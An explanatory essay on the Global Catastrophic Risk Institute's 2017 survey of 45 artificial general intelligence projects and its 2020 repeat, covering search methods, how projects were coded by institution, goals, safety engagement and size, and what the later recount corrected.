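# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2017 survey of artificial general intelligence projects

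## What the survey asked and how it found AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* is a 99-page working paper by Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilization as a whole. Baum dated the paper November 12, 2017, and it appeared on the preprint server SSRN four days later as GCRI Working Paper 17-1. He tried to list every active project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He found 45 and described each by seven attributes, including its host institution, country and size. He presented the result as the first survey of AGI projects "in terms of ethics, risk, and policy." Researchers had published at least eleven surveys of AGI and related fields between 2007 and 2016, but they asked technical questions about how a system works, how far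 its builders have come and whether the approach looks promising. They also picked out noteworthy examples, whereas Baum wanted to include every project, because anyone drafting a law or treaty needs to know which countries it has to cover.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Baum's definition, is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, while narrow AI works only within a particular field or set of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is narrow because it could not have beaten him at anything else. The organizers of the AGI conference series recall that the field of AI began with the goal of building general AI and turned to narrow systems because the original task proved so hard. An AGI need not be advanced, since it could in principle handle many kinds of problem without handling any of them especially well. It could also match humans overall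 while thinking very differently from them.

Baum drew on scholarly papers, project websites, press articles and other web pages. He polled nobody for the survey, though he had done so before. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, Baum and colleagues had asked 21 people at the AGI-09 conference when AGI would arrive and what it might do to society. The median participant gave even odds of an AI passing a Turing test by 2040. The 2017 survey gathered public information about who was building what, rather than expert opinion about the future. On some points, such as a project's goals, that information was only what the project's members had chosen to write.

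### The arguments behind the questions

Baum thought that the existing literature on AGI risk was mostly theoretical and drew little on real projects. He therefore took his questions from that literature and looked for facts relevant to them. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey, kept much of the 2017 text, and matched each question to the argument that prompted it.

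The most formal of these arguments is a game-theoretic model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams race to build AGI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AGI turns out well with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing to that rival.

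Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from staying behind is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay in front must keep its safety no higher than that. With a margin of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If *e* rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Extra teams increase the risk because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second place.

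In the model, risk rises with the number of projects, how strongly each prefers its own AGI, and how closely matched they are. To get data on all three, Baum counted the projects, recorded their stated goals, and estimated their size as a rough substitute for capability. He recorded goals because he reasoned that teams with conflicting goals have more to fear from a rival's victory.

None of these measurements fits the model exactly. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that a project's size could be a misleading guide to its capability, which also depends on talent, funding, computing power, management and the soundness of the technical approach. Projects often do not disclose the first four, and experts disagree about the last. A larger number of projects also does not always make cooperation harder. They cite research on collective action showing that small groups often cooperate better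 when members can watch one another and discourage free-riding, while large groups do better when the task requires pooled resources. Finally, the model concerns teams with some chance of winning, but a list of every active project counts a one-person effort the same as a corporate laboratory.

Baum was also interested in goals for ethical reasons. Some researchers pursue AGI as an intellectual achievement and others for its effects on the world, and Baum expected the first group to pay less attention to its dangers. Researchers also disagreed about whom AGI should serve. The AGI researchers Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel had both defended "cosmism," the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos and not only humanity. De Garis suggested that a world of superior artificial beings might be worth creating even if it meant eliminating humans, while Goertzel insisted that humans should be free to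 decide whether to join such a world. If views like these were common among AGI projects, a shared policy on AGI would be hard to imagine.

The survey asked about institutions because some proposals suit one kind of organization and not another. In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested that research institutions set up boards to stop AGI work that is too dangerous, much as existing boards vet experiments on human subjects. That might work at a university, but it is less clear who would impose it on a start-up. In an earlier poll by Baum, participants estimated the chance of a bad outcome if the first AGI to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. AI Impacts notes that they reached no consensus.

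Goertzel and Bostrom disagreed about open-source code, which anyone may download and reuse. Goertzel wanted AGI developed in the open as an alternative to large corporations, which he thought concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their own favor. Bostrom replied, in effect, that giving everyone the same code tightens the race, which in the model above means a smaller *d*. Which of them is right depends on whether one fears a single powerful owner more than many evenly matched competitors. Data on who publishes code cannot settle that, but it does show how much code is already public and so can't be withdrawn.

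The survey asked about military connections because Shulman had warned in 2009 that nations might seek AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance" and destabilize international relations. In 2017, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin called it "the future." Fitzgerald and colleagues think that such statements referred mainly to narrow AI, and they add that some officials had distanced themselves from AGI, for example at a series of events that the Obama White House sponsored. Leaders' enthusiasm for AI was therefore poor evidence of a military AGI program, so Baum had to look at the projects themselves.

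The location of projects matters because a country's regulations apply only within its borders. A national law would be much more effective if most projects were in one country than if they were scattered across many. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty in 2013 to keep dangerous work from moving to countries without rules. In 2016, Matthew Scherer examined regulation by the US government, which he thought had advantages over regulation by individual states and might lead to a treaty later.

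Experts also disagreed about how much safety work AGI needs. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky held that seemingly minor mistakes in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic. Goertzel and others thought that builders could train an AGI to have safe goals with no more than ordinary care, and a few writers dismissed the danger as impossible or too remote to bother with. Baum had a view of his own here. With Anthony Barrett he had built a model, published in 2017, of how a self-improving AI could come to cause a catastrophe. Six things must all happen:

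- superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intelligence) must be possible;
- someone must create the initial AI that improves itself;
- attempts to contain it must fail;
- its builders must fail to give it safe goals;
- it must not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing must deter it from acting.

Checking projects' documents for safety work gives some evidence about the fourth condition. The evidence is limited because a project may do safety work without publishing it, and a project that publishes a lot of it may still fail.

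### The search

No register of AGI projects existed, so Baum had to compile one. He drew on the projects he already knew and ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. He also looked for projects in earlier technical surveys, including Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a review of the field's ideas and systems, and in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the proceedings of the AGI conferences up to that time. He then followed up on further papers and web pages that he found through these sources. A later survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues used all of these methods and added the company database Crunchbase, the code-hosting site GitHub, and suggestions from readers.

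This produced many candidates that were rejected on closer inspection, and an appendix to the 2020 report lists them with a reason for each. Goertzel's review contributed Neurogrid, a Stanford project that makes low-power hardware for simulating brains, and 4D/RCS, a control system for uncrewed vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neurogrid was left out because it is hardware that someone might use for AGI, and 4D/RCS because it appeared to be inactive and had never been explicitly about AGI. A small company called 2AI had put the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab, a joint venture of Google and NASA, on its own list of AGI projects, but Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign that the lab was aiming at AGI. Xapagy, a program for reasoning about stories, won an award from within the AGI community for the best AGI idea of 2014, but they left it out as inactive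 and, because of its focus on narrative, "ultimately narrow AI."

Most of these methods find people who publish. A university group that had presented its system to other AGI researchers would turn up in all of the journal, conference and technical survey searches. Baum could find a young company with a website and no papers only through a keyword search, a passing mention or his own knowledge. A list made this way probably contains too many academic projects relative to commercial ones.

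### What counted as an AGI project

To be included, a project had to be working to build AGI. Under the wording of the survey's 2020 update, a project qualified if it identified itself as an AGI project or did research and development on something that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It did not have to use the term AGI, and the researchers did not assess its chances of success.

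The survey covered only projects that were building AGI, which excluded many related ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, study how to make advanced AI safe, but neither was developing an AGI. Baum counts a computer emulation of a brain as a type of AGI, so the survey includes Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brains. It excludes the US government's BRAIN Initiative, also a very large project, because its purpose is basic neuroscience. The chief scientist of the software company Salesforce reportedly hoped to build AGI, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no work toward it in Einstein, the company's AI product, and excluded the product.

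A project also had to be active. In 2020 this meant a visible update, such as a publication, a blog post or a change to its website, within a three-year period. The update did not have to report technical progress, since a project might do its research in private. Fitzgerald and colleagues used a window of 2015 to 2017 to reassess the field as of 2017, but they do not say whether Baum had used the same window. Using it would have made little difference to his list, because they included all 45 of his projects in their count for 2017.

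The most consequential rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks on data) and related methods, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues state this rule for the 2020 survey. It very probably applied in 2017 too, since they mention no change to it and nearly all the work they cite to defend it dates from 2015 and 2016.

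Fitzgerald and colleagues give two practical reasons for not including every deep learning group. There were too many to examine project by project, and including them all would have swamped the other projects, leaving the "unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work." Neither reason depends on whether deep learning could lead to AGI, a dispute they report without taking a side. Paul Christiano had argued that deep learning might extend to AGI, while Claes Strannegård, Pei Wang and others thought that AGI would need different algorithms. Strannegård and Wang each led projects on Baum's list.

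The survey therefore sorted deep learning groups by how they described themselves. The 45 included Real AI, a small Hong Kong company working on the premise that deep learning can scale up to AGI, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Google Brain, another Google AI group, is in the 2020 appendix of rejected candidates. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI, but they describe its work as mainly machine learning and judge it "not sufficiently focused on AGI." Yet in June 2017, five months before Baum's paper, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere had published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. A rule based on declared purpose could not take such work into account, however much it eventually contributed to general AI.

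Baum used only public sources, so he could easily have missed a classified military program or a secretive company. In their 2020 entry on Apple, Fitzgerald and colleagues note the company's reputation for secrecy and report only that they found no indication of AGI work. They also say that they searched mainly in English, and nothing suggests that Baum searched more widely in 2017. This is a serious limitation for a survey meant to inform international policy. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in both Chinese and English, and found a significant body of research on technologies that could lead to AGI. Those papers are later than Baum's survey and do not show that he missed any particular project, but they do show how much someone who reads Chinese could find.

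The AGI field also had no agreed boundary. Goertzel had called the AGI community a "fuzzy set," a mathematical term for a collection whose members belong to it to varying degrees. Fitzgerald and colleagues adopt this description and accept that another researcher with the same documents could therefore reasonably produce a different list. They offer theirs as "one take on AGI R&D" and give their reasons beside each entry so that readers can disagree.

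## How the 45 projects were classified and what the survey found

Baum sorted what he had read about each project into countable categories, a procedure social scientists call coding. Some of this took no judgment, such as recording that the University of Southern California is a university in the United States. Coding a project's goals or its attitude to safety required much more interpretation. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the same 45 projects under slightly different rules. The counts below are theirs unless credited to someone else. Of the more than 300 entries (seven attributes for each project), they changed only 18 because of the new rules and six to correct mistakes.

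### Institutions, source code and military connections

Of the 45 projects, 20 had academic hosts, 11 belonged to private corporations, six to publicly traded corporations, five to nonprofits and four to governments, while two had no host institution. These figures add up to 48 because three projects had two kinds of host. Public universities counted as academic, so the government category consisted mostly of state research bodies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two of the four government projects, and Singapore's main defense research agency ran another.

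These categories show who housed a project but not who paid for it. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, counts as academic because a Swiss university led it, but the European Commission had committed $1 billion to it over ten years, partly in the hope that brain simulation would revive the European economy. The Chinese internet company Baidu received government money for AI, and several American university projects relied partly on defense grants. Governments were therefore more involved in these projects than the count of four government projects suggests, although Fitzgerald and colleagues saw little sign that any government was determined to develop AGI itself.

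The second attribute was source code. A project was open if anyone could download at least some of the code for its AGI work, restricted if it gave out code only on request, and closed otherwise. Twenty-five projects were open, three restricted and 17 closed. Baum's statement that most projects publish open-source code is true, but by a small margin and on a generous definition. A company that released one piece of its system counted the same as CogPrime, a project led by Ben Goertzel, later renamed OpenCog, that was open-source by design. Baidu also released software, but none of it was for AGI, so its project was classified as closed.

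A project's openness could also change. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that a Texas company has been building since 1984, was open from 2001 to 2017 and then required a license. A copy of the old version was still on GitHub in 2020.

The survey counted any link to the military as a military connection, including grants for basic research and work unrelated to AGI. LIDA, a model of the mind at the University of Memphis, qualified because the US Navy had funded an earlier program from the same group and used it for "job distribution." Cyc's owner had a $25 million contract to analyze terrorism for the US military. Ten projects had military connections, two had none, and 33 were unspecified, meaning that the public record did not show whether they had any.

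Fitzgerald and colleagues count ten projects with military connections in 2017 but name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The tenth must be Cyc, which was among the nine projects with military connections they found in 2020. Two of those nine had acquired their connections since 2017, and three other projects that had connections in 2017 had become inactive, so the 2017 total was ten, including Cyc.

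Eight of the ten were at American universities, and most of these had grants from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or the Office of Naval Research. *Artificial Prometheans* (Menchaca 2020), an undergraduate thesis that used Baum's original data, also counts eight, but it lists a Harvard project called MicroPsi where Fitzgerald and colleagues list LIDA. Either way, the pattern is of military agencies funding academic research on how minds work, and nothing in it resembles the national drive for AGI that Shulman had warned about.

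A project's military connections were labeled "none" only if military work was ruled out. AERA, an Icelandic project, rejected military work on principle, and European funding limited the Human Brain Project to civil purposes. Many of the 33 projects labeled "unspecified" probably had no military connections, since they did no military work and most were not at the kinds of institution that tend to have such connections.

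### Countries

Each project had one lead country, where its leadership worked, and could have partner countries that formally took part. The 45 projects were present in 30 countries, 14 of which led at least one project. According to Menchaca, the United States led 23 projects and was a partner in seven more, while China led six and was a partner in one. China's lead on one of those six, Goertzel's SingularityNET, is doubtful because Fitzgerald and colleagues later gave it a different lead country.

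Of the 45 projects, 33 (73 percent) involved the United States or China. Menchaca's total of 37 counts four projects twice. Three of the China-led projects had American partners, and the American-led CogPrime had a Chinese partner.

Baum reported that almost all the projects, including all of the larger ones, were in the United States or a country allied with it. "Allied" seems to mean something closer to "friendly" here, since two of the largest projects were in Lausanne, and Switzerland is neutral. Menchaca lists only four countries outside this group with any part in a project: Brazil, China, Ethiopia and Russia.

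The figure of 30 countries depends heavily on the Human Brain Project, which was active in 19 of them, and on the rule that co-authoring a paper did not usually count as a partnership. ACT-R, a model of human thinking at Carnegie Mellon University, listed 110 collaborating institutions, also in 19 countries, but it has no partner countries in the survey. Its list included researchers who had long since moved on, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could not confirm any current institutional partner. They decided that counting every co-authorship would be unmanageable, and noted that a looser rule would have added countries such as Mexico, Morocco and Sri Lanka. The data on lead countries are more reliable, and more useful for deciding whose laws would apply.

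### Goals

The survey distinguished six kinds of goal. Humanitarian projects aim to benefit humanity as a whole. Intellectualist projects aim to advance knowledge, or treat building AGI as an intellectual achievement in its own right. Transhumanist projects aim to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI. The other three goals are profit for the builders, animal welfare, and the good of natural ecosystems, which the survey calls ecocentrism.

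Twenty-three projects stated intellectualist goals, 19 humanitarian, three ecocentric and two transhumanist. Two stated animal welfare as a goal, and one stated profit. Twelve projects stated more than one goal, and ten stated none that fitted these categories. The Human Brain Project had three goals. One was animal welfare, because the project hoped that simulated brains would reduce the need for experiments on live animals.

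The survey counted only explicit statements made by a project or its members, so it lists just one profit goal despite 17 corporate affiliations. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, said it was formed to build neural networks for industrial inspection and control, and it invited visitors to its website to discuss automating their businesses. Baum listed profit among its goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues later removed it because the company had never explicitly stated that goal and, according to a press profile, its co-founder chose projects for what the machine would learn rather than for the fee.

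The goal counts rely on public statements, and Fitzgerald and colleagues presume that many of the companies seek profit without stating it. That can't be assumed of all of them. GoodAI, a Czech company, said that building AGI was "not about making money," and Vicarious, in San Francisco, also rejected profit as a goal. A company might also sell products mainly to pay for research that it thinks will help people. Public statements can't show which of these motives a company has, and they are even less likely to reveal the motives that would worry a regulator most. No project said that it wanted AGI for military advantage or personal gain, but a project with either motive would be unlikely to say so.

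Even when the statements are sincere, "benefiting humanity" can mean different things. One project might mean more wealth and another more freedom or happiness. Two teams in the racing model could both want to benefit humanity and still care a lot about not losing to each other, if each thought that only it could be trusted with AGI. The count of 19 humanitarian projects is therefore weak evidence that the projects would be content to see one another win.

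### Safety and size

On safety, a project was active if it had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, moderate if it acknowledged the problem without working on it, and dismissive if it argued that the concern was mistaken. Thirteen projects were active, four were moderate, two were dismissive, and the other 26 were unspecified. One of the dismissive projects was HTM, a system modeled on the human neocortex, whose leader, Jeff Hawkins, had written, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity."

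The survey's "active" label covers very different amounts of safety work. DeepMind researched long-term safety with OpenAI. CogPrime got the same label because its developers said they believed their AGI should behave more ethically than any human. Cyc got it because its commercial partner claimed that the software gives reasons for its conclusions, which makes it easier for experts to check. The survey also counted projects as active if they did some safety work but dismissed other people's fears, which further raises the number of active projects.

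The "unspecified" label is harder to interpret. For Baidu, Baum noted remarks by its former chief scientist, Andrew Ng, that the company took safety seriously and that fears of killer robots were "overblown," but didn't count them because they weren't about AGI. Leabra, an American project that models the brain, was unspecified in 2017 only because Baum had missed a paper from that year with some early ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected the entry, but they call Leabra "moderate" in one part of their report and "active" in another.

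Even allowing for unpublished safety work, Fitzgerald and colleagues find the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect." How fair that is probably depends on the project. A university group that has published dozens of papers and none on safety has most likely done little about it, because such groups report their work by publishing it. A lack of safety publications shows much less about a young company with a website and no papers. The company might or might not have a safety plan, and it may not have got far enough with AGI for the question to come up.

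Project size was based mainly on the number of full-time staff, with adjustments for funding, publications and other signs of scale. Thirteen projects were small (about five people or fewer), 12 small-medium (5 to 15), 14 medium (15 to 30), two medium-large (30 to 50) and four large (50 or more). The large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. Baum had judged size more informally and had put Blue Brain one category lower.

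Only the AGI part of a project counted toward its size, and outsiders could not easily measure that. Microsoft Research AI had more than 100 researchers, but much of their work was on other things, so the survey classified it as medium-large. Where a project did not list its staff, Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated the number from LinkedIn. The top size category had no upper limit, and the largest teams had well over 100 full-time people. The smallest were hobby projects that took up less than one person's working week.

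### DeepMind and Soar

Two well-known projects, Soar and Google's DeepMind, show how the rules worked together. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of how a whole mind is organized. John Laird leads the project at the University of Michigan, with a spinoff company called SoarTech. The table gives both projects' classifications in 2020. The only change to DeepMind's since 2017 was the addition of France as a partner country.

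| Attribute | DeepMind | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Public corporation | Academic and private corporation |
| Source code | Open | Open |
| Military connections | Unspecified | Yes |
| Countries | Led from the UK, with partners in Canada, France and the US | Led from the US, with two partner countries |
| Stated goal | Humanitarian | Intellectualist |
| Engagement on safety | Active | Neither active nor moderate |
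| Size | Large | Medium or smaller |

The difference in military connections is partly due to how the survey treated related companies. SoarTech was formally part of Soar and heavily advertised military uses, mostly tactical ones. Google had extensive contracts with the US Department of Defense, but the survey did not count them because they seemed unrelated to DeepMind. Yet it classified DeepMind as a public corporation only because Google, its parent company, was one. Each decision is reasonable, but the survey did not treat the parent company consistently.

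DeepMind's goal was also hard to classify. The company named climate change as a problem that AI could help with, which could be an ecocentric goal, a humanitarian one or both. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose humanitarian because DeepMind had written of "helping humanity tackle some of its greatest challenges." If DeepMind had written about protecting ecosystems instead, they would have classified the same research differently. They advise readers to treat the results on goals with more caution than the others.

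### The two clusters

DeepMind and Soar also fit the main pattern Baum found across the attributes. Academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety, while corporate projects tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity and were more likely to be active on safety. The American university projects with military funding formed a group within the academic cluster. OpenAI, one of the largest projects, belonged to neither cluster in 2017. Like many of the companies, it had a humanitarian goal and was active on safety, but it was a nonprofit.

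The claim about goals is well supported. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that, among projects active in 2020, 12 of 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals and 26 of 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian ones. Military money seemed to make no difference. Eight of the nine projects with military connections that year were intellectualist, and the exception, Cyc, was the only one that belonged solely to a company. A project's stated goal is therefore more closely associated with its type of institution than with its funder.

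That may be partly because universities and companies describe their work differently. The survey classified ACT-R as intellectualist because its website discussed academic research and did not mention wider effects. This is normal for a university group, which writes mostly for other researchers, whereas a company has to persuade customers and the public. The cluster is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in how projects describe themselves than of a difference in what the people in them want.

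The difference on safety is only one or two projects, much smaller than the word "cluster" suggests. Academic projects made up 20 of the 45, so if they had been as likely as the others to be active on safety, about six of the 13 active projects would have been academic. At least four were: AERA, LIDA, NARS at Temple University, and FLOWERS, a French robotics project that was also part of a government institute. Leabra is a fifth if one accepts the more generous of its two labels.

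The 2020 figures point the same way. Of the projects that belonged only to companies, 19 of 42 (45 percent) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of 13 purely academic projects (38 percent). One more academic project with either rating would have closed the gap. When labels can be as uncertain as Leabra's, a difference this small is weak evidence.

The survey found many ties between projects, though none of the seven attributes recorded them. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy and a home city. Paul Rosenbloom, who led Sigma, had earlier helped lead Soar. A joint project once combined the ACT-R and Leabra models. The list therefore contains fewer than 45 independent competitors, and Fitzgerald and colleagues take these ties as a sign of a community that works at least partly toward common goals. That seems right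 for the university groups. It is less clear for DeepMind and OpenAI, because a laboratory gives up far less by doing safety research with a rival than by slowing down to let the rival catch up.

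## How the survey was cited, corrected and repeated in 2020

By June 2026, readers had downloaded Baum's paper from SSRN 7,131 times and viewed its abstract 28,715 times, which put it 2,506th in the site's ranking. Two works that cite the paper used it mainly as a ready-made list of AGI projects.

In the introduction to their *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter recommended the survey as an inventory of projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety. They gave it one sentence and did not discuss its counts. Marcus Hutter leads AIXI, one of the 45 projects in the survey. AIXI is a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent that would need infinite computing power, and researchers have written programs that approximate it.

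Menchaca relied on the list much more. He used it to choose cases for a comparison of the United States and China, and described it as containing all of the world's publicly known AGI projects. He also cited Baum when placing Blue Brain in China, although the project is in Lausanne. His main finding was that the Chinese government ran most of China's AGI projects, but the survey classified only two of the six China-led projects as hosted by state bodies. He may have been thinking of the Communist Party's influence over private companies, which the survey did not record. Baum was not at fault for any of this, but a reader who believed that the list was complete would also have trusted its percentages, some of which turned out to be wrong.

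Published criticism of the survey is scarce. The most thorough examination of it came from GCRI itself, three years later.

### The 2020 repeat

Fitzgerald and colleagues collected their data between June and September 2020. Besides the earlier search methods, they used Crunchbase, GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey, including Marek Rosa, the head of GoodAI.

The 2020 survey found 72 active projects, 33 from Baum's list and 39 new. Of the new projects, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub, one from readers' suggestions and 13 from the older methods. The older methods alone would have found 46 projects, one more than Baum's 45, so nearly all of the apparent growth to 72 came from searching in more places.

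To measure real growth, Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out which of the newly listed projects had already existed in 2017. Twenty-four had, and the other 15 started later. They also found BasicAI, a small project that was active in 2017 but had stopped by 2020. Adding these 25 projects to Baum's 45 gives at least 70 active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had become inactive and 15 others had started, so the researchers concluded that the field had changed little.

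That comparison slightly understates the growth. Six of the 70 projects, including the companies Mindtrace and Olbrain, had no public presence in 2017. The Internet Archive shows that their websites went up after that year, although the sites or other information give the projects earlier starting dates. Some projects presumably also had no public presence in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that there were about six. Counting only projects that were publicly visible in each year, the number rose from 64 to 72, or by about 13 percent, still far less than the apparent 60 percent rise in the published totals, from 45 to 72.

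The total also depends on how much evidence of work a project must show to be counted. Besides the 72, Fitzgerald and colleagues listed 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of doing so. Most were small companies with profiles on Crunchbase or GitHub that used words such as "superintelligence." Some may have been doing the work in private, and others may have used the words to attract attention. Including all of them would have raised the total from 72 to 111, a larger difference than any change in the field between 2017 and 2020.

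### How complete the first list was

Baum had found 45 of the 70 projects, or 64 percent. Excluding the six he could not have seen, he had found 45 of 64, or 70 percent. Both percentages are upper limits because 70 is the minimum number of projects.

The overlap between the two surveys' lists can't be used to estimate how many projects both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry the mark, but this method requires the second catch to be independent of the first. Fitzgerald and colleagues started from Baum's list, so all 45 of his projects were certain to be in their count for 2017.

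Both searches probably missed some short-lived projects. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects (27 percent) were inactive by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 he had missed. If the missed projects had closed at the same rate, the 24 survivors would imply about 33 missed projects in all, including about nine closures. This is a rough estimate, and the rate might have been different because the closures on Baum's list were mostly at universities, while the missed projects were mostly companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues think it unlikely that many projects disappeared from view, since Crunchbase and GitHub profiles usually stay online after a project ends.

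Baum's coverage looks better when weighted by project size. Of the 25 projects he missed, 15 were small, nine were small-medium, and one, a private company called Graphen, was medium. He found every project larger than that. If the 25 had the most staff their size categories allow, about 240 people in total, and Baum's 45 had the fewest, about 530, his list would still include 69 percent of the people working on the 70 known projects. This calculation is crude, since the categories also reflected funding and publications, but its staffing assumptions all lower Baum's share, so the true figure was probably higher.

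### What the missing projects change

Subtracting the 45 recoded projects from the 70 in the recount shows what the missed projects were like.

| Attribute | Baum's 45, recoded | The 25 he missed | All 70 active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic institution | 20 | 1 | 21 | 15 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 21 | 32 | 39 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 14 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 5 | 28 | 26 |
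| Open-source code | 25 | 7 | 32 | 33 |
| Military connections | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 3 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Small or small-medium | 25 | 24 | 49 | 53 |
| Large | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Baum had missed one of the 21 academic projects but 21 of the 32 at private corporations. One would expect this bias from his search methods. Including the missing projects lowers the academic share of the field in 2017 from 44 to 30 percent and raises the private corporate share from 24 to 46 percent.

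This reverses the order of the two main goals. Of the 70 projects, 33 are humanitarian and 28 are intellectualist. The number that gave profit as a goal rises from one to four, which is still very low for a field with so many companies.

Baum was also wrong that most projects publish open-source code. Only 32 of the 70 projects, or 46 percent, do. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that many of the companies keep their code private for commercial reasons, and that this could mean the field is more competitive than the first survey showed.

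None of the 25 projects that the 2017 survey missed had identifiable military connections, so the number of projects with such connections in 2017 remains ten. By 2020, both projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had acquired military connections by collaborating with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

The 25 projects the survey missed weaken Baum's claim that companies were more likely than universities to work on safety. Only three of them (12 percent) were active on safety, compared with 13 of the original 45 (29 percent). Of the 25, 21 were private companies, and at least 18 of those had no visible safety program. Baum had based his claim on a sample that left out most of the small companies.

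Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore added a third cluster to Baum's two. It consists mostly of small private corporations that are not active on safety and state a range of goals. Many of the newly found companies hoped to sell AGI as a product, though few said that profit was their aim. Some companies did discuss the risks. The small American company developing Brain Simulator II published a thorough discussion of long-term dangers. Monad, another American company, acknowledged that AGI might be dangerous but thought this implausible if its builders did their work correctly.

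Seven of the missed projects were moderate on safety. The share of projects that were either active or moderate on safety hardly changes, from 38 percent of the 45 to 39 percent of the 70. So the small companies were about as likely as the others to mention safety, but much less likely to have a program for it. They had only a handful of staff each, and many may have had nobody to spare.

### Closures and corrections

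Eight of the 12 projects that became inactive had leaders at universities, and several ended because the leader left. Stuart Shapiro retired from the State University of New York at Buffalo, which ended SNePS. Itamar Arel left DeSTIN, at the University of Tennessee, for industry. Claes Strannegård moved from Alice in Wonderland to Animats, another project on the list. Among the others, Microsoft bought the Canadian company Maluuba and dissolved it, and Singapore's defense research project stopped showing activity after its leader left.

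Fitzgerald and colleagues expected more academic projects to close because senior researchers led several of those that remained. Often their only evidence that a project had closed was a lack of public activity. Real AI, a small Hong Kong company, was listed as closed for "apparent inactivity," but a company that had stopped updating its website could still have been operating.

The 2020 survey also served as a check on Baum's coding of the projects that continued. Fitzgerald and colleagues changed 22 entries because the projects had changed. They also corrected six mistakes, of which two concerned safety, two concerned goals, one concerned a lead country and one a partner country. That is an error rate of about 2 percent, which is low for work that required so much interpretation. The true rate may be higher, because they reused Baum's coding for inactive projects that the new rules did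 not affect.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also seem to have left at least one mistake in the entry for AIXI. Baum had found no stated goal for the project. They changed this to humanitarian because Hutter had written in a 2005 book that human-level AI was worth pursuing to "reap the benefits." The change almost certainly corrected an oversight, since the book was already 12 years old when Baum did his survey and the new rules on goals were stricter than his. But they left AIXI's engagement on safety as unspecified, which is hard to defend. Everitt and colleagues cite studies from 2011 onward that use the AIXI framework to study agents that can modify themselves, and they list their own university, where Hutter led the project, among the prominent institutions in AGI safety. Hutter's part in writing a review of the safety literature should have been enough for a rating of at least moderate.

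The survey's coders did not count the earlier safety work of AIBrain's chief scientist, because he had not done it for the company. That reasoning does not apply to AIXI, since the safety studies use AIXI itself. Counting AIXI as engaged on safety raises the share of purely academic projects with that label in 2020 to 6 of 13, or 46 percent, which closes the small gap between universities and companies.

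The institute that had published the original did all of this checking, with Baum among the authors. Several outsiders commented on drafts, including Goertzel and Rosa, who were well placed to catch factual mistakes about their own projects but also had an interest in how those projects looked. Fitzgerald and colleagues do not report having two people code the same documents separately and compare the results, the usual way to measure how much a classification depends on who does it.

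Their report also introduces the 72 projects as 70 in its appendix and, in a passage on China, calls an increase from three partnerships to four a decrease. Neither mistake affects a conclusion, but together with the AIXI label they suggest that an independent team would have found more than six errors.

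## The survey's policy conclusions and how they have fared

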